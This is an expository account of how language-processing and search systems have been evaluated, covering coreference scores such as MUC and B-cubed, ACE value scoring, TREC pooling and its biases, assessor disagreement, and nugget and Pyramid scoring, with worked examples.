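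The event task remained the hardest. Annotators' F-measures on the launch scenario ranged from 85% to 97%, so people could extract most of the information reliably. Only five groups entered this task, while twelve entered the names task. Once groups no longer had to build a complete system, many chose a part they could do well. *TIPSTER Information Extraction Evaluation* (Marsh, 1998) concludes that coreference and event templates still needed more research.

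### How to score a chain

Names are fairly simple to score, because a program can compare each marked expression with the key. Coreference is harder, because the same answer can be recorded in several ways. If A, B and C all refer to Dooner, an annotator can link B to A and C to A, or B to A and C to B. MUC-6's *Coreference Task Definition* acknowledges that, under the original scoring rules, this arbitrary choice could affect the recall of an incomplete answer.

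*A Model-Theoretic Coreference Scoring Scheme* (Vilain, Burger and colleagues, 1995) solved this by comparing groups of mentions instead of particular links. A mention is any expression that refers to something, and all the mentions of one thing form a chain. Joining four mentions takes at least three links, no matter which links are used. The method counts how many links would need to be added to a system's output to restore each chain in the answer key.

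Let S be a chain in the key, |S| the number of mentions in it, and |p(S)| the number of pieces into which the system's output divides it. A mention that the system missed counts as a piece of its own. Then, adding up over all the chains in the key:

recall = Σ(|S| − |p(S)|) / Σ(|S| − 1)

Suppose the key has one chain, {A, B, C, D}, and a system returns {A, B} and {C, D}. The system has split the four mentions into two pieces, so it found two of the three necessary links, and its recall is (4 − 2) / (4 − 1) = 2/3.

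To compute precision, the program reverses the roles of the key and the output and counts how many pieces the key divides each output chain into. Here each of the system's chains lies entirely within the key's chain. Although the system missed a link, it added no false ones, so precision is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 1.

This treats incomplete answers fairly, but it is lenient towards systems that join too many mentions. For example, the key might also contain a second chain, {E, F}, and a system might put all six mentions into one chain. If A to D refer to Dooner and E and F to James, the system has merged two men into one. Yet its recall is perfect, and because only one of the five links in its chain is wrong, its precision is (6 − 2) / (6 − 1) = 4/5.

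A group at the University of Pennsylvania proposed B-cubed as an alternative to the MUC score at MUC-7. In *Description of the UPenn CAMP System as Used for Coreference*, Baldwin, Morton and colleagues (1998) objected that the MUC score treats all wrong links as equally harmful, although joining two long chains confuses many more mentions than joining a long chain to a short one. The MUC score also gives no credit for correctly leaving a mention on its own.

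B-cubed scores each mention separately and, in its basic form, averages the results. A mention's precision is the share of its chain in the output that belongs with it according to the key, and its recall is the share of its chain in the key that the system put with it. In the merged chain, A, B, C and D each have a precision of 4/6, and E and F each have 2/6. The average precision is 20/36, or 0.56, well below the MUC score's 0.80.

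The choice of score can change which system wins. Compare the merged chain with a cautious answer that joins only {A, B}, {C, D} and {E, F}:

| Output | MUC recall | MUC precision | MUC F | B-cubed recall | B-cubed precision | B-cubed F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six in one chain | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Three pairs | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The MUC score ranks the system that treats Dooner and James as the same man above the one that missed a link. B-cubed reverses that ranking, which seems right for anyone who wants to collect facts about each man. Baldwin and colleagues accept that the MUC score is still useful for checking a program's individual decisions. Their own system's recall was 45% by a slightly modified MUC score but only 31% by B-cubed, and from this they learned that the system was failing to join up long chains.

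Later scores did not settle the question. CEAF, which Xiaoqiang Luo proposed in 2005, pairs each chain in the key with at most one chain in the output. Its simplest form counts the mentions that the paired chains share, and gives both answers in the table the same score of 0.67. The organisers of two large shared tasks on coreference, in 2011 and 2012, ranked systems by an average of the MUC score, B-cubed and a version of CEAF. Averaging keeps any one score's weakness from deciding the ranking, but it is hard to say what the average measures.

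### ACE

MUC's successor, Automatic Content Extraction (ACE), began with a pilot study in 1999. It replaced the single large event template with a fixed set of simpler facts that could appear in any news story. The programme started with entities and added relations in 2002, with events planned for 2004 (Doddington, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004, *The Automatic Content Extraction (ACE) Program*).

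Entities were of seven types, including people, organisations, vehicles and weapons. Relations connected two entities, such as an owner and a company, or a parent and a child. Events had participants with roles, and the 2004 plan had five broad types of event, including movement, transfer and destruction.

When finding names, a MUC system marked the words, whereas an ACE system had to identify the thing they referred to and gather all its mentions, including descriptions and pronouns, so coreference became part of the main task. NIST's *The ACE 2008 Evaluation Plan* (2008) gives the example of "Miami", which means a city in a sentence about its growth but a football team in a sentence about defeating Atlanta. A system that treated both as the same thing would be wrong, even though it had found the right word each time.

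ACE's official score estimated how much a system's output would be worth to a user. For entities, the formula was:

total value = Σ (value of the entity × sum of the values of its mentions)

The values depended on the type of entity and the type of mention. The program paired the system's entities with those in the key, much as the MUC scorer paired templates. It then reduced the value of any entity with the wrong type and penalized any that had no match in the key. Scores for relations and events worked similarly, but also depended on how well the system had identified the entities involved.

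Suppose, to simplify, that the key has four entities worth one point each, and that each invented entity subtracts a point. A system that finds two and invents three scores 2 − 3 = −1, or −25% of the possible value. Its F-measure would be 44%. The ACE score suits users who would rather have no report than a false one, but someone has to decide what each type is worth and how much to subtract for a false alarm. Participants found the resulting scores unintuitive, and most published research went back to precision and recall.

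The Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania prepared the data, and had different annotators mark 5 to 10% of it again from scratch. In 2002 their agreement on English entities had a value score of 86, but their agreement on relations scored only 35, rising to 52 the next year. Some of the gap may come from disagreements about the entities, which lower the score for relations too. Even so, ACE still had the problem that the SemEval volunteers met in 1994, and the consortium revised the rules again after the 2003 evaluation to make its annotators more consistent.

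Most of ACE's work treated each document separately. For the last round, NIST's *Automatic Content Extraction 2008 Evaluation (ACE08)* announced an additional version of the entity and relation tasks, in which systems had to recognise the same person or organisation across documents.

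## Judging relevance in collections too large to read: pooling at TREC

The people who wrote answer keys for MUC and ACE could read every document in the test set, so they knew how many facts a perfect system would find. Nobody can do this for a search test of realistic size. Some TREC collections hold more than a million documents. A person who spent thirty seconds on each would need over 8,000 hours, or more than four working years, to find everything relevant to one topic. TREC's main search task used about fifty new topics a year.

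Precision is fairly easy to measure in a collection too large to read, since someone can read the ten documents that a system returned. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the relevant documents that no system has found and no person has read.

Cranfield's test collections rested on the assumption that the relevance judgments were complete. *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, by Ellen Voorhees of NIST, lists this assumption and another, that one set of judgments can represent everyone who might search. TREC had to give up the first assumption and had good reason to doubt the second. Much of the research on TREC's methods has examined how much this matters.

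### Building a pool

In 1975, Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a way to find most of the relevant documents without reading the whole collection. If many different systems search for the same thing, most of the relevant documents should appear near the top of at least one system's list, so people need to read only the tops of the lists. TREC adopted this method, called pooling, for its ad hoc task, in which systems search a fixed collection for documents on new topics.

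The assessors begin by writing candidate topics. They try each one on the collection to estimate how many relevant documents it has, and the organisers drop topics with too many or too few. A finished topic usually has a short title, a one-sentence description, and a narrative that explains what counts as relevant. Topic 200, for example, is about how foreign textile imports have affected the American textile industry. Under its narrative, the effects can be good or bad, and the industry includes dyeing, weaving and textile research.

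The participating groups then run their systems and submit a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents for each topic. Most runs are automatic. In a manual run, people may rephrase the query, read some of the results and combine the best lists. Manual runs reveal little about the software, but the organisers encourage them because they bring in relevant documents that the automatic runs miss.

For each topic, NIST takes the top 100 documents from each run. If there are too many runs, it uses only those that each group nominates. It merges the documents into a pool and removes duplicates. For example, if one run's top three documents are 401, 402 and 403, and another's are 403, 401 and 407, the pool contains four documents. NIST sorts the pool by document number so that assessors cannot tell which system returned a document or how high that system ranked it.

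Finally, an assessor, if possible the person who wrote the topic, reads every document in the pool and marks it relevant or not relevant. One relevant passage is enough, even in a long document. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. In the ad hoc collections after TREC-4, the assessors marked about 6% of the pooled documents as relevant. This low figure is mildly reassuring because it suggests that they read well past the point where relevant documents were common.

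### Average precision

Users would rather have the relevant documents at the top of the list, and average precision rewards systems that put them there. For each relevant document that the system returned, the scorer works out the precision at that rank, meaning the share of documents down to that point that are relevant. A relevant document that the system missed contributes zero. If R is the number of known relevant documents, and P(k) is the precision at rank k, then:

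AP = (1/R) × Σ P(k)

The sum covers every rank k at which the system returned a relevant document.

Suppose that the assessors know of three relevant documents for a topic. A system returns one at rank 1 and one at rank 3, and misses the third. Its precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so:

AP = (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.56

If the same two documents had appeared at ranks 10 and 30, the score would have been 0.06.

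Now suppose that no assessor ever read the document at rank 2. Perhaps someone built this system after the judging, and none of the earlier runs had ranked that document in its top 100. The scorer counted it as wrong. If it was in fact relevant, the topic has four relevant documents and the system put three of them in its first three places:

AP = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75

The missing judgment lowered the system's score by 0.19, but a missing judgment can also raise a score. If the system had failed to return the undiscovered document, its true score would be (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42, instead of the reported 0.56.

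A system's mean average precision, or MAP, is the average of its AP over all topics. It became one of TREC's main scores for ad hoc search. Every topic has the same weight, whether it has three relevant documents or three hundred.

A simpler score is precision at a fixed rank, such as the share of the first ten documents that are relevant. This fits the habits of people who search the web, but it depends heavily on how many relevant documents the collection contains. At TREC-6, seven groups ran the same systems on a 20-gigabyte collection and on a 2-gigabyte subset of it. Precision in the first twenty results was on average 39% higher on the full collection, while MAP showed no such increase. Precision rose because the larger collection had more relevant documents to fill the top places.

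### Why fifty topics

A system that does very well on one topic may do badly on the next because the topic's wording doesn't match that of the documents. With only five topics, a system could win through one or two lucky matches. To find out how many topics are enough, researchers compare two systems on two separate sets of topics and count how often the winner changes. The winner changes less often when the sets are larger or the gap between the systems is wider.

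Chris Buckley, of Sabir Research, and Voorhees studied the reliability of common measures in 2000. They confirmed the rule of thumb that an experiment needs at least 25 topics and that 50 is better. They also found that precision in the first 30 documents had about twice the error rate of average precision. They advised anyone using precision in the first ten documents to have many more than 50 topics or to insist on a very large difference before declaring a winner.

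More topics would always help, but someone has to judge the documents for each one. Voorhees reports in *Building Reusable Test Collections* that TREC-COVID, a collection for testing searches of research on the pandemic, needed about 69,000 judgments for its 50 topics. Only people with biomedical expertise could make the judgments.

### What the pools missed

Justin Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined the pools of the third, fourth and fifth TRECs. He found that they left out many relevant documents, especially for topics that already had many known ones, so TREC's recall figures were generally too high.

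Undiscovered relevant documents need not make comparisons unfair. If every system loses about the same amount of credit, the ranking does not change, and Voorhees reports that these documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics. The greater worry was a system that had not contributed to the pool, because assessors had read the top 100 documents from every contributing system but not from that one. This matters because most people who use a test collection do so after the conference, with systems that did not exist when the assessors did their work.

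Zobel devised a test to estimate how unfairly a collection would score a run that had not contributed to its pool. The test takes a run that did contribute, deletes every relevant document that only this run had found, and scores the run again. The change in its score is the estimate. NIST later preferred a stricter version that deletes the documents found only by one group, since runs from the same group tend to resemble each other.

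Scores changed by 2.2% on average for TREC-3 and by 0.5% for TREC-5. Under the stricter version, the change for TREC-8's ad hoc collection was 0.8%. Switching assessors can change a score by as much, so researchers accepted these collections as reusable. The changes were larger for two cross-language collections, averaging 6.3% and 8.0%, because too few groups had contributed runs in some of the languages.

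Zobel also reduced the pools to see how deep they had to be. Taking only the top ten documents from each run did substantial harm, but taking the top fifty did not. For some years, fifty looked like a safe minimum for any collection.

### When the collection outgrows the pool

In 2005 NIST built a new test collection, AQUAINT, from about a million newswire articles. NIST reused 50 topics that had proved difficult for systems on an older collection half the size. Fifty runs each contributed their top 55 documents, and the runs were varied, so NIST expected a good pool.

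One of the runs came from Buckley, who built his queries from documents that assessors had already marked relevant to the same topics in the older collection. For each topic, he searched for the 250 words that occurred most often in those documents, instead of relying on the topic's wording. The run's MAP was 0.266, only slightly above the median, but it contributed 405 relevant documents that none of the other 49 runs had put in the pool. If the run had not contributed to the pool, it would have scored 0.202, nearly a quarter less.

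Buckley, Voorhees and two NIST colleagues published an explanation in 2007. Most search systems rightly rank documents that contain words from the topic's title first. In a small collection, these documents become scarcer well before the bottom of the pool, which leaves room for relevant documents that use other words, but in a large collection they fill the whole pool.

The judgments fit this explanation. On average, a title word appeared in about 59% of the relevant documents in the older collection and 72% of those in AQUAINT, and the figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics. Journalists had presumably not changed how they wrote, and it is much more likely that the assessors never saw many of the relevant documents in which the title words were rarer. So no fixed pool depth is safe, because the depth needed depends on the size of the collection.

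TREC was also building collections of 25 million web pages at that time, and these probably had a worse form of the same bias. Yet Zobel's test showed little sign of it, with an average change of only 3.9% for the 2005 collection. Nearly all the groups had searched for the title words, so when the test removed the documents that one group had found, the judgments still suited that group's system. The test works only if at least one contributing system is unusual enough to expose the bias.

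This bias doesn't affect comparisons between two systems that both contributed to the pool. If a new system beats the published results despite the bias, the improvement is real, because unjudged documents could only have lowered its score. The main danger is that a good new method may look like a failure and its inventor will drop it.

Deeper pools would help, but for 25 million pages they would have to be too deep to judge in practice, so researchers have looked for better ways to choose which documents to judge. In 2017 one TREC track used a "bandit" method, named after slot machines. A program treats each run as a slot machine and favours whichever one is currently yielding relevant documents, so assessors spend less time on irrelevant ones.

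The method can go wrong when the assessors have too little time for the number of relevant documents. Voorhees tested it on an older topic with 324 known relevant documents and a budget that averaged 300 judgments per topic. One run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100, and the program kept choosing documents from it until that run had supplied a third of all the relevant documents in the final set. Other systems had found different relevant documents, which then counted against them. Voorhees concludes that the goal should be an unbiased set of relevant documents rather than the largest possible one. She adds that nobody knows how to guarantee an unbiased set or prove that an existing one is unbiased.

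### Scores for incomplete judgments

Another approach is to leave the unjudged documents out of the score. In 2004 Buckley and Voorhees introduced bpref, short for "binary preference", which depends only on the order of the judged documents. A system loses credit each time it ranks a document that an assessor rejected above one that an assessor accepted:

bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − n/R)

The sum covers the relevant documents that the system returned. For each of them, n is the number of rejected documents ranked above it, up to a maximum of R. (If the assessors rejected fewer than R documents in all, the scorer divides n by that smaller number.)

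In the earlier example, the system returned known relevant documents at ranks 1 and 3 and missed a third. Its scores depend as follows on what the assessors did with the document at rank 2:

| Document at rank 2 | AP | bpref |
|---|---|---|
| Judged not relevant | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Never judged | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Judged relevant | 0.75 | 0.75 |

AP treats a document nobody read the same way as one an assessor rejected, but bpref does not. When the judgments are fairly complete, the two measures rank systems in much the same order.

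However, bpref still gives credit only for known relevant documents. If most of these contain the title words, a system that finds unjudged relevant documents without those words gets no credit for them under either bpref or MAP. On the collections of 25 million web pages, the two scores ranked the systems almost identically. For a while this seemed to show that the pools were sound, but in hindsight both scores probably left out the same relevant documents.

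A third method has assessors judge a random sample of documents from different depths, then estimates what average precision would have been with full judgments. Voorhees considers this fair to the contributing systems, but warns that the estimate's quality varies widely with how the organisers draw the sample, and that the collection may be less reusable.

All these methods work best when relevant documents are rare. On some TREC-COVID topics, the assessors marked almost three-quarters of the documents they read as relevant, compared with the usual 6% in older collections. Such a high rate would normally suggest that many relevant documents had not been found, but Voorhees's checks indicated that the collection was stable. She points out that the systems were good, partly relevant articles counted as relevant, the collection contained duplicates, and for some topics the assessors had read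 about 1% of the collection, a very large share by TREC's standards.

The Deep Learning track, which tests neural-network search systems, had more trouble in 2021, when its collection grew sharply. Voorhees, Nick Craswell and Jimmy Lin discussed the problem in *Too Many Relevants* (2022). Parry, Fröbe and colleagues report in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) that NIST discourages researchers from using that year's collection, and that both NIST and participants doubted that anyone could measure recall on it.

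Giving up on recall and scoring only the top of the list does not help much. If a topic has thousands of relevant documents, all competent systems can fill their first ten places with them and get the same perfect score. The organisers could write narrower topics, but the results would then apply only to narrow searches. They also cannot tell how many relevant documents a topic has until the assessors have done much of the judging.

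### When assessors disagree

Even a complete set of judgments would record only one person's opinion on each topic. Critics of test collections had long argued that relevance is too subjective a basis for measurement. Studies of small collections, by Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton in 1968 and by Robert Burgin in 1992, had found that judges disagreed a great deal but that this made little difference to how the systems ranked. Voorhees (1998) tested whether this was also true of TREC.

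Voorhees used the topics from TREC-4. Each topic's author had already judged its pool, and two more assessors then judged each topic independently. NIST counts 14 assessors in all, some of whom judged more topics than others. For each topic, the new assessors received up to 200 documents that the author had marked relevant and up to 200 that the author had rejected, rather than the whole pool. Voorhees left out one topic because one of the new assessors had found nothing relevant to it, which left 48.

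She measured agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents both assessors marked relevant divided by the number that at least one marked relevant. If each assessor marks ten documents and they have six in common, their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

The real figures were about as low. The author's overlap was 0.42 with one of the new assessors and 0.49 with the other, and the overlap for all three together was 0.30. All three were experienced and judged the same documents from the same written topic.

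The true agreement was probably even lower. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) notes that the sample contained 91% of the documents the author had accepted but only 14% of those the author had rejected. The sample therefore left out most of the documents that only a new assessor would have accepted. The two overlaps fall to 0.30 and 0.35 when extrapolated to the whole pool.

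Voorhees then tested how the choice of assessor affected the ranking of systems. A full set of judgments can use any one of the three assessors for each topic, so 48 topics give 3⁴⁸ possible sets, or about 8 × 10²². She scored the TREC-4 runs against many of these sets and ranked the runs by MAP each time. She also tried a lenient set, which counted a document as relevant if any assessor did, and a strict set, which required all three to agree.

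To compare two rankings, she used Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of systems change places. With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in the opposite order, then:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and a ranking and its reverse have a tau of −1. Suppose one assessor's judgments rank four systems A, B, C, D and another's rank them A, C, B, D. Five of the six pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings and one pair, B and C, is not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

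The mean tau between the rankings was 0.938. TREC-4 had 33 systems that searched the full collection, or 528 pairs of systems, and at that tau only about 16 pairs would swap order. NIST reports similar results with other versions of the queries, other measures, other kinds of assessor, and group opinions instead of individual ones.

A second data set, from TREC-6, was a harder test. A University of Waterloo team had judged documents independently while preparing a manual run. Its members had different backgrounds from NIST's assessors, worked differently, and used three grades of relevance. Voorhees counted the middle grade as not relevant. The team's overlap with the official judgments was only 0.33. Even so, the correlations between rankings across the two data sets ranged from about 0.89 to 0.95.

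### What Voorhees concluded

In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees argues that critics of test collections have misunderstood their purpose, which is to find out which of two systems is better. Disagreement between assessors matters only if it changes which system scores higher, and her experiments suggest that it seldom does.

The scores themselves do change with the assessor, and Voorhees says that an absolute score has no meaning on its own. Even a person could not achieve the maximum of 1.0. If one of the two assessors with six documents in common submitted her list as a run, and the other's judgments served as the key, she would get 60% precision and 60% recall. Scores from TREC-7 and TREC-8 are not comparable either, because they come from different documents, topics and assessors. A system that scores 0.30 one year and 0.35 the next may not have improved.

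Rankings should be more stable than scores because a strict or lenient assessor shifts every system's score on a topic in the same direction. Assessors also disagree mainly about borderline documents, and averaging over about 50 topics evens out much of the remaining effect of their disagreements. But this reasoning assumes that the disagreements are unrelated to which system returned the document.

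That assumption can fail when people help to produce a run, because their idea of relevance may match one assessor's but not another's. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites TREC's Legal track, in which people and software worked together to find documents for lawsuits. When the organisers corrected the assessors' errors, the relative scores changed a lot. The paper also mentions a simulation in which overly generous assessors disrupted the ranking of systems but strict ones did not.

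Tau can also be high when a single system's rank changes a lot. After the second round of TREC-COVID, Voorhees rescored the 143 runs from the first round with the additional judgments. The new rankings had a tau of about 0.95 with the old ones, both for MAP and for precision in the first five documents. But one run moved 19 places by MAP, and one moved 33 places by precision. These changes came from newly judged documents and not from new assessors, but they show that a high average over thousands of pairs guarantees little about any one system's rank. The 1998 experiment also did not address relevant documents that the pools had missed, since all its assessors chose from documents that the same systems had found.

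Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Deep Learning track's 2019 collection, which differs from TREC-4 in ways that should increase disagreement. Its 43 topics are short web search queries with no narrative, its documents are brief passages, and its relevance scale has four grades. One query, "dog day afternoon meaning", could refer to the phrase or to the film. Eight retrieval researchers made new judgments, with two assigned to each topic.

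With four grades, the overlap with the official judgments was between 0.11 and 0.19. When Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant and not relevant, the overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48, close to Voorhees's figures. The mean tau between system rankings was 0.897, so her main result held.

The exceptions were mostly newer systems that used large language models or were trained on their output. Some of these dropped significantly in the ranking under the new judgments, including one that used GPT-4o to reorder traditional keyword search results. Parry and colleagues also ranked the passages by their own annotators' average grades and scored that ranking against the official judgments, as if it came from a search system. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the annotators' ranking scored 0.81, and the best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80.

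The figure of 0.81 is only a rough ceiling, because just eight academics took part and they worked under different conditions from NIST's assessors. But it suggests that further gains on this collection may mean little. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of use have fitted systems to the original assessors' opinions, because researchers pick the methods that score well on the collection and then train new systems to imitate them. If this has happened, disagreements between assessors would no longer be independent of the systems, and Voorhees's result would become less dependable the longer a collection stays in use.

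## Scoring answers and summaries that can be worded in many ways

Every document in a TREC collection has a fixed number, so once an assessor has judged a document, a program can use that judgement to score any later system that returns it. Written answers and summaries are harder to score automatically because they can be worded in many ways. "46", "forty-six" and "at the age of 46" all correctly give the baseball player Nolan Ryan's age when he retired, and two good summaries of the same news story may not share a single sentence. A program that compared them word for word with an answer key would reject many correct answers. The organisers could pay people to read each new answer or accept a cheaper score that was sometimes wrong.

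### Short answers

TREC added a question answering track in 1999. The questions had short factual answers, such as the number of calories in a Big Mac. For each question, a system returned a ranked list of up to five text snippets, each with the number of a supporting document. Assessors then decided which snippets contained a correct answer.

The score for a question was the reciprocal rank, as TREC's *Question Answering Collections* explains. This is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct snippet, or zero if none of the five was correct. A run's score is the mean over all N questions:

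MRR = (1/N) × Σ (1/rank)

If a system's first correct snippet is at rank 1 for one question and rank 3 for another, and it has no correct snippet for a third, its score is (1 + 1/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.44.

The best systems answered about 70% of the questions in 1999 and about 65% in 2000. Voorhees (2001), in *The TREC Question Answering Track*, still considers the 2000 result a significant improvement, because that year's questions came from real users and were much harder than the 1999 questions, which people had made up for the test.

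Assessors can disagree even about short answers. One might accept a year where another wants the full date. In *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, Voorhees and Tice (2000) found that assessors legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered the question, but comparisons between systems were still stable, much as they were when assessors disagreed about relevance.

By 2002 systems had to return a single answer to each question. Two assessors judged each answer independently, and a member of NIST's staff settled any disagreement. *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2004) lists the four labels the assessors could use. The table applies them to answers to the question "Who was the first black heavyweight champion?"

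| Label | Answer returned | Supporting document |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | "Joe Louis" | Any |
| Not supported | "Jack Johnson" | Mentions Johnson but does not say he was the first |
| Not exact | "Jack Johnson, who won the title" | Says he was the first |
| Correct | "Jack Johnson" | Says he was the first |

Only the last label earned credit. Some questions had no known answer in the collection (22 of 230 in 2004), and for these a system had to return "NIL". The best system that year got 77% of the factual questions right, while the best run from the tenth-placed group got 21%.

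### Answer patterns

Developers want to test a system many times between conferences, when no assessor is available. NIST gave them answer patterns, which are rules a program uses to decide which strings of characters to accept. NIST compiled these patterns from the answers that assessors had approved.

A pattern for the question about Nolan Ryan might accept any string that contains "46". It would then reject the correct answer "forty-six" and accept the wrong answer "46 wins". Pattern writers can add variants, but they cannot foresee every wording a future system will produce.

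Patterns also ignore the supporting document. The Jack Johnson question is a real case from Lin (2005), *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*. The answer was right, but nobody could have learned it from the accompanying document, which said that Joe Louis was the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson to get close to the crown. Such cases were common among systems that found their answers on the web and then looked for a document in TREC's collection to support them. One of these systems could not find a supporting document for about a quarter of its otherwise correct answers.

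NIST therefore published lists of the documents that assessors had accepted as support. Under strict scoring, an answer had to match a pattern and come from a listed document. This rejected correct answers, because the lists had only about four documents per question and many other documents contained the answers. Lin had a person find answers by hand for 100 questions from 2002. These answers should have scored close to 1.0, apart from differences of opinion, but their strict score was 0.53.

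Lin then applied Zobel's test, rescoring each run without its own group's contributions to the lists. The top run of 2003 fell from 0.649 to 0.446, which would have put it in seventh place. The drop was far larger than in document retrieval because assessors had read only one answer per question from each run. Researchers therefore cannot fairly compare a new system's strict score with the published results.

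### Nuggets

A good answer to "Who is Christopher Reeve?" contains several facts, and an answer with half of them deserves some credit. NIST developed the nugget method for questions like this, first in a small pilot study and then at TREC in 2003.

A nugget is a fact small enough for an assessor to decide, yes or no, whether a response contains it. The assessor first reads all the systems' responses together, then writes a list of nuggets based on them and on earlier research on the question. The assessor marks each nugget as "vital" if a good answer must include it, or "okay" if it is worth including but not necessary. The assessor then checks which nuggets each response contains, whatever the wording.

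Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* gives the list of nuggets for Reeve, the actor paralysed in a riding accident. Three are vital (actor, accident, and treatment or therapy) and three are okay, including his autobiography and his campaigning on spinal cord injuries. One system's response mentioned that he was an actor, had the accident, and had become a spokesman for the cause.

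The response has two of the three vital nuggets, so its recall is 2/3. The okay nugget does not count towards recall.

Precision is harder, because someone would have to count all the facts in the response, including the useless ones. In a trial, assessors found this unworkable. Voorhees asks how many facts there are in a fragment about Reeve starring on Sunday in ABC's remake of *Rear Window*. The method therefore uses length as a rough substitute. Each nugget found, vital or okay, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. If the response is no longer than its total allowance, its precision is 1. Otherwise:

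precision = allowance / length

The final score is an F-measure that strongly favours recall. From 2004 TREC set β to 3, which gives:

F = 10PR / (9P + R)

The Reeve response has three nuggets and an allowance of 300 characters. It is about 170 characters long, so its precision is 1 and its score is 0.69. If the system had used 600 characters to state the same facts, precision would have dropped to 0.5, but the score only to 0.65. If it had left out the accident, the score would have fallen to 0.36. With this weighting, a system loses little by adding a doubtful sentence and may gain a lot.

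The pilot had eight runs and 25 questions, and two assessors judged each question independently. The best run scored 0.69 on one set of judgments and 0.76 on the other, but the two sets ranked the runs in the same order except for one pair that was almost tied. The weight given to precision affected the ranking more than the choice of assessor did. When Voorhees increased that weight, a run whose responses averaged 165 characters overtook the original winner, whose responses averaged 936.

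The results were less clear at full scale. With the 50 definition questions of 2003, two runs had to differ by 0.1 to give 95% confidence that one was really better, and few runs were that far apart. In 2004 the organisers made room for more of these questions by arranging the test around 65 subjects. For Franz Kafka, a system had to say where and when he was born, give his ethnic background and list his books. A last question, "Other", asked for anything else of interest about him, and assessors scored the answers by nuggets.

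Some groups submitted two runs with identical responses to the "Other" questions, which provided an accidental check on the assessors' consistency. In one pair, 12 of the 64 scored questions received different marks. The errors mostly cancelled out, and no pair's average scores differed by more than 0.012. NIST did not correct the inconsistent marks, because doing so would have hidden the error rate and favoured groups that had submitted duplicates.

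The division into vital and okay nuggets was a more serious weakness. A system that found no vital nuggets scored zero, however many okay ones it found, and some questions had only one vital nugget. The only one for the F-16 fighter aircraft was that the first ones were built in 1974. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, report that the median score was zero for 22 of the 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004, and 44 of 75 in 2005. On such questions, a fairly useful response could get the same score as a worthless one. Lin and Demner-Fushman took their solution from research on summaries.

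### The Pyramid method

In the first years of DUC, from 2001 to 2003, a person wrote one model summary of a set of articles, and assessors estimated how much of its content each system's summary expressed. The estimates were subjective and not very stable. A system could also lose credit for including something important that the model's author had left out.

Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, assume that no single best summary exists. Their Pyramid method uses several human summaries of the same articles and gives more weight to facts that more of the writers included.

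The method has two steps. First, annotators break the human summaries down into content units, each of which, according to *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024), is a short sentence or phrase that describes one fact. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. There are usually many units with low weights and few with high ones, hence the name. In the second step, annotators check which units a system's summary expresses. Then:

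score = total weight of the units expressed / highest total possible with the same number of units

Suppose that four people summarise some articles about a gas leak on an offshore platform, and that their summaries yield these units:

| Content unit | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gas leaked from the platform | 4 |
| The leak injured nobody | 3 |
| The operator evacuated the crew | 2 |
| The operator's share price fell | 1 |

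A system's summary mentions the leak and the share price, for a total of 4 + 1 = 5. The best two-unit summary would mention the leak and the lack of injuries, for a total of 4 + 3 = 7. The system therefore scores 5/7, or 0.71.

Another summary might say that nobody was hurt and that the operator evacuated the crew. Its weights total 3 + 2 = 5, so it also scores 5/7, although it shares no facts with the first. This is partly by design, since Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown set out in *The Pyramid Method* to find a measure that allows summaries with different content to be equally good. But the method adds up the weights as if each fact were useful on its own. The second summary never mentions the gas leak, so a reader would wonder what the crew was fleeing from.

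The Pyramid score also ignores how well a summary reads, so NIST's assessors judged that separately. At TAC in 2008, systems summarised one set of news articles and then a later set, for a reader who already knew the earlier news. Each summary could be up to 100 words long. *Overview of the 2008 Text Analysis Conference* (Dang, 2008) lists three scores: the Pyramid score for content, one for readability, and one for "overall responsiveness", for which assessors asked themselves what they would pay for the summary. The second summaries were harder for systems and scored lower on content and responsiveness.

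In 2010 the organisers also told systems what to include. A summary of an accident had to cover what happened, when, where and why, who was affected, the damage, and any response. This probably made the human summaries more alike, because their writers no longer had to guess what the reader wanted to know. The broader question of what a reader needs a summary for remained open. Spärck Jones (2001) had already argued in *Automatic language and information processing* that evaluations were neglecting it.

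### Nuggets with weights

Lin and Demner-Fushman applied the same idea to question answering with less work. They kept one NIST assessor's list of nuggets and asked nine more people to label each nugget vital or okay. A nugget's weight is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest such count for that question. Recall is then the total weight of the nuggets found, divided by the total weight of all nuggets.

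For AARP, the American organisation for older people, the nugget "largest seniors organization" has a weight of 1.0, the minimum age of 50 has 0.9, and the fact that volunteers do most of the work has 0.2. The weights of all the nuggets add up to 3.9, so a response that mentions only the volunteers now has a recall of 0.2/3.9, or 0.05, instead of zero.

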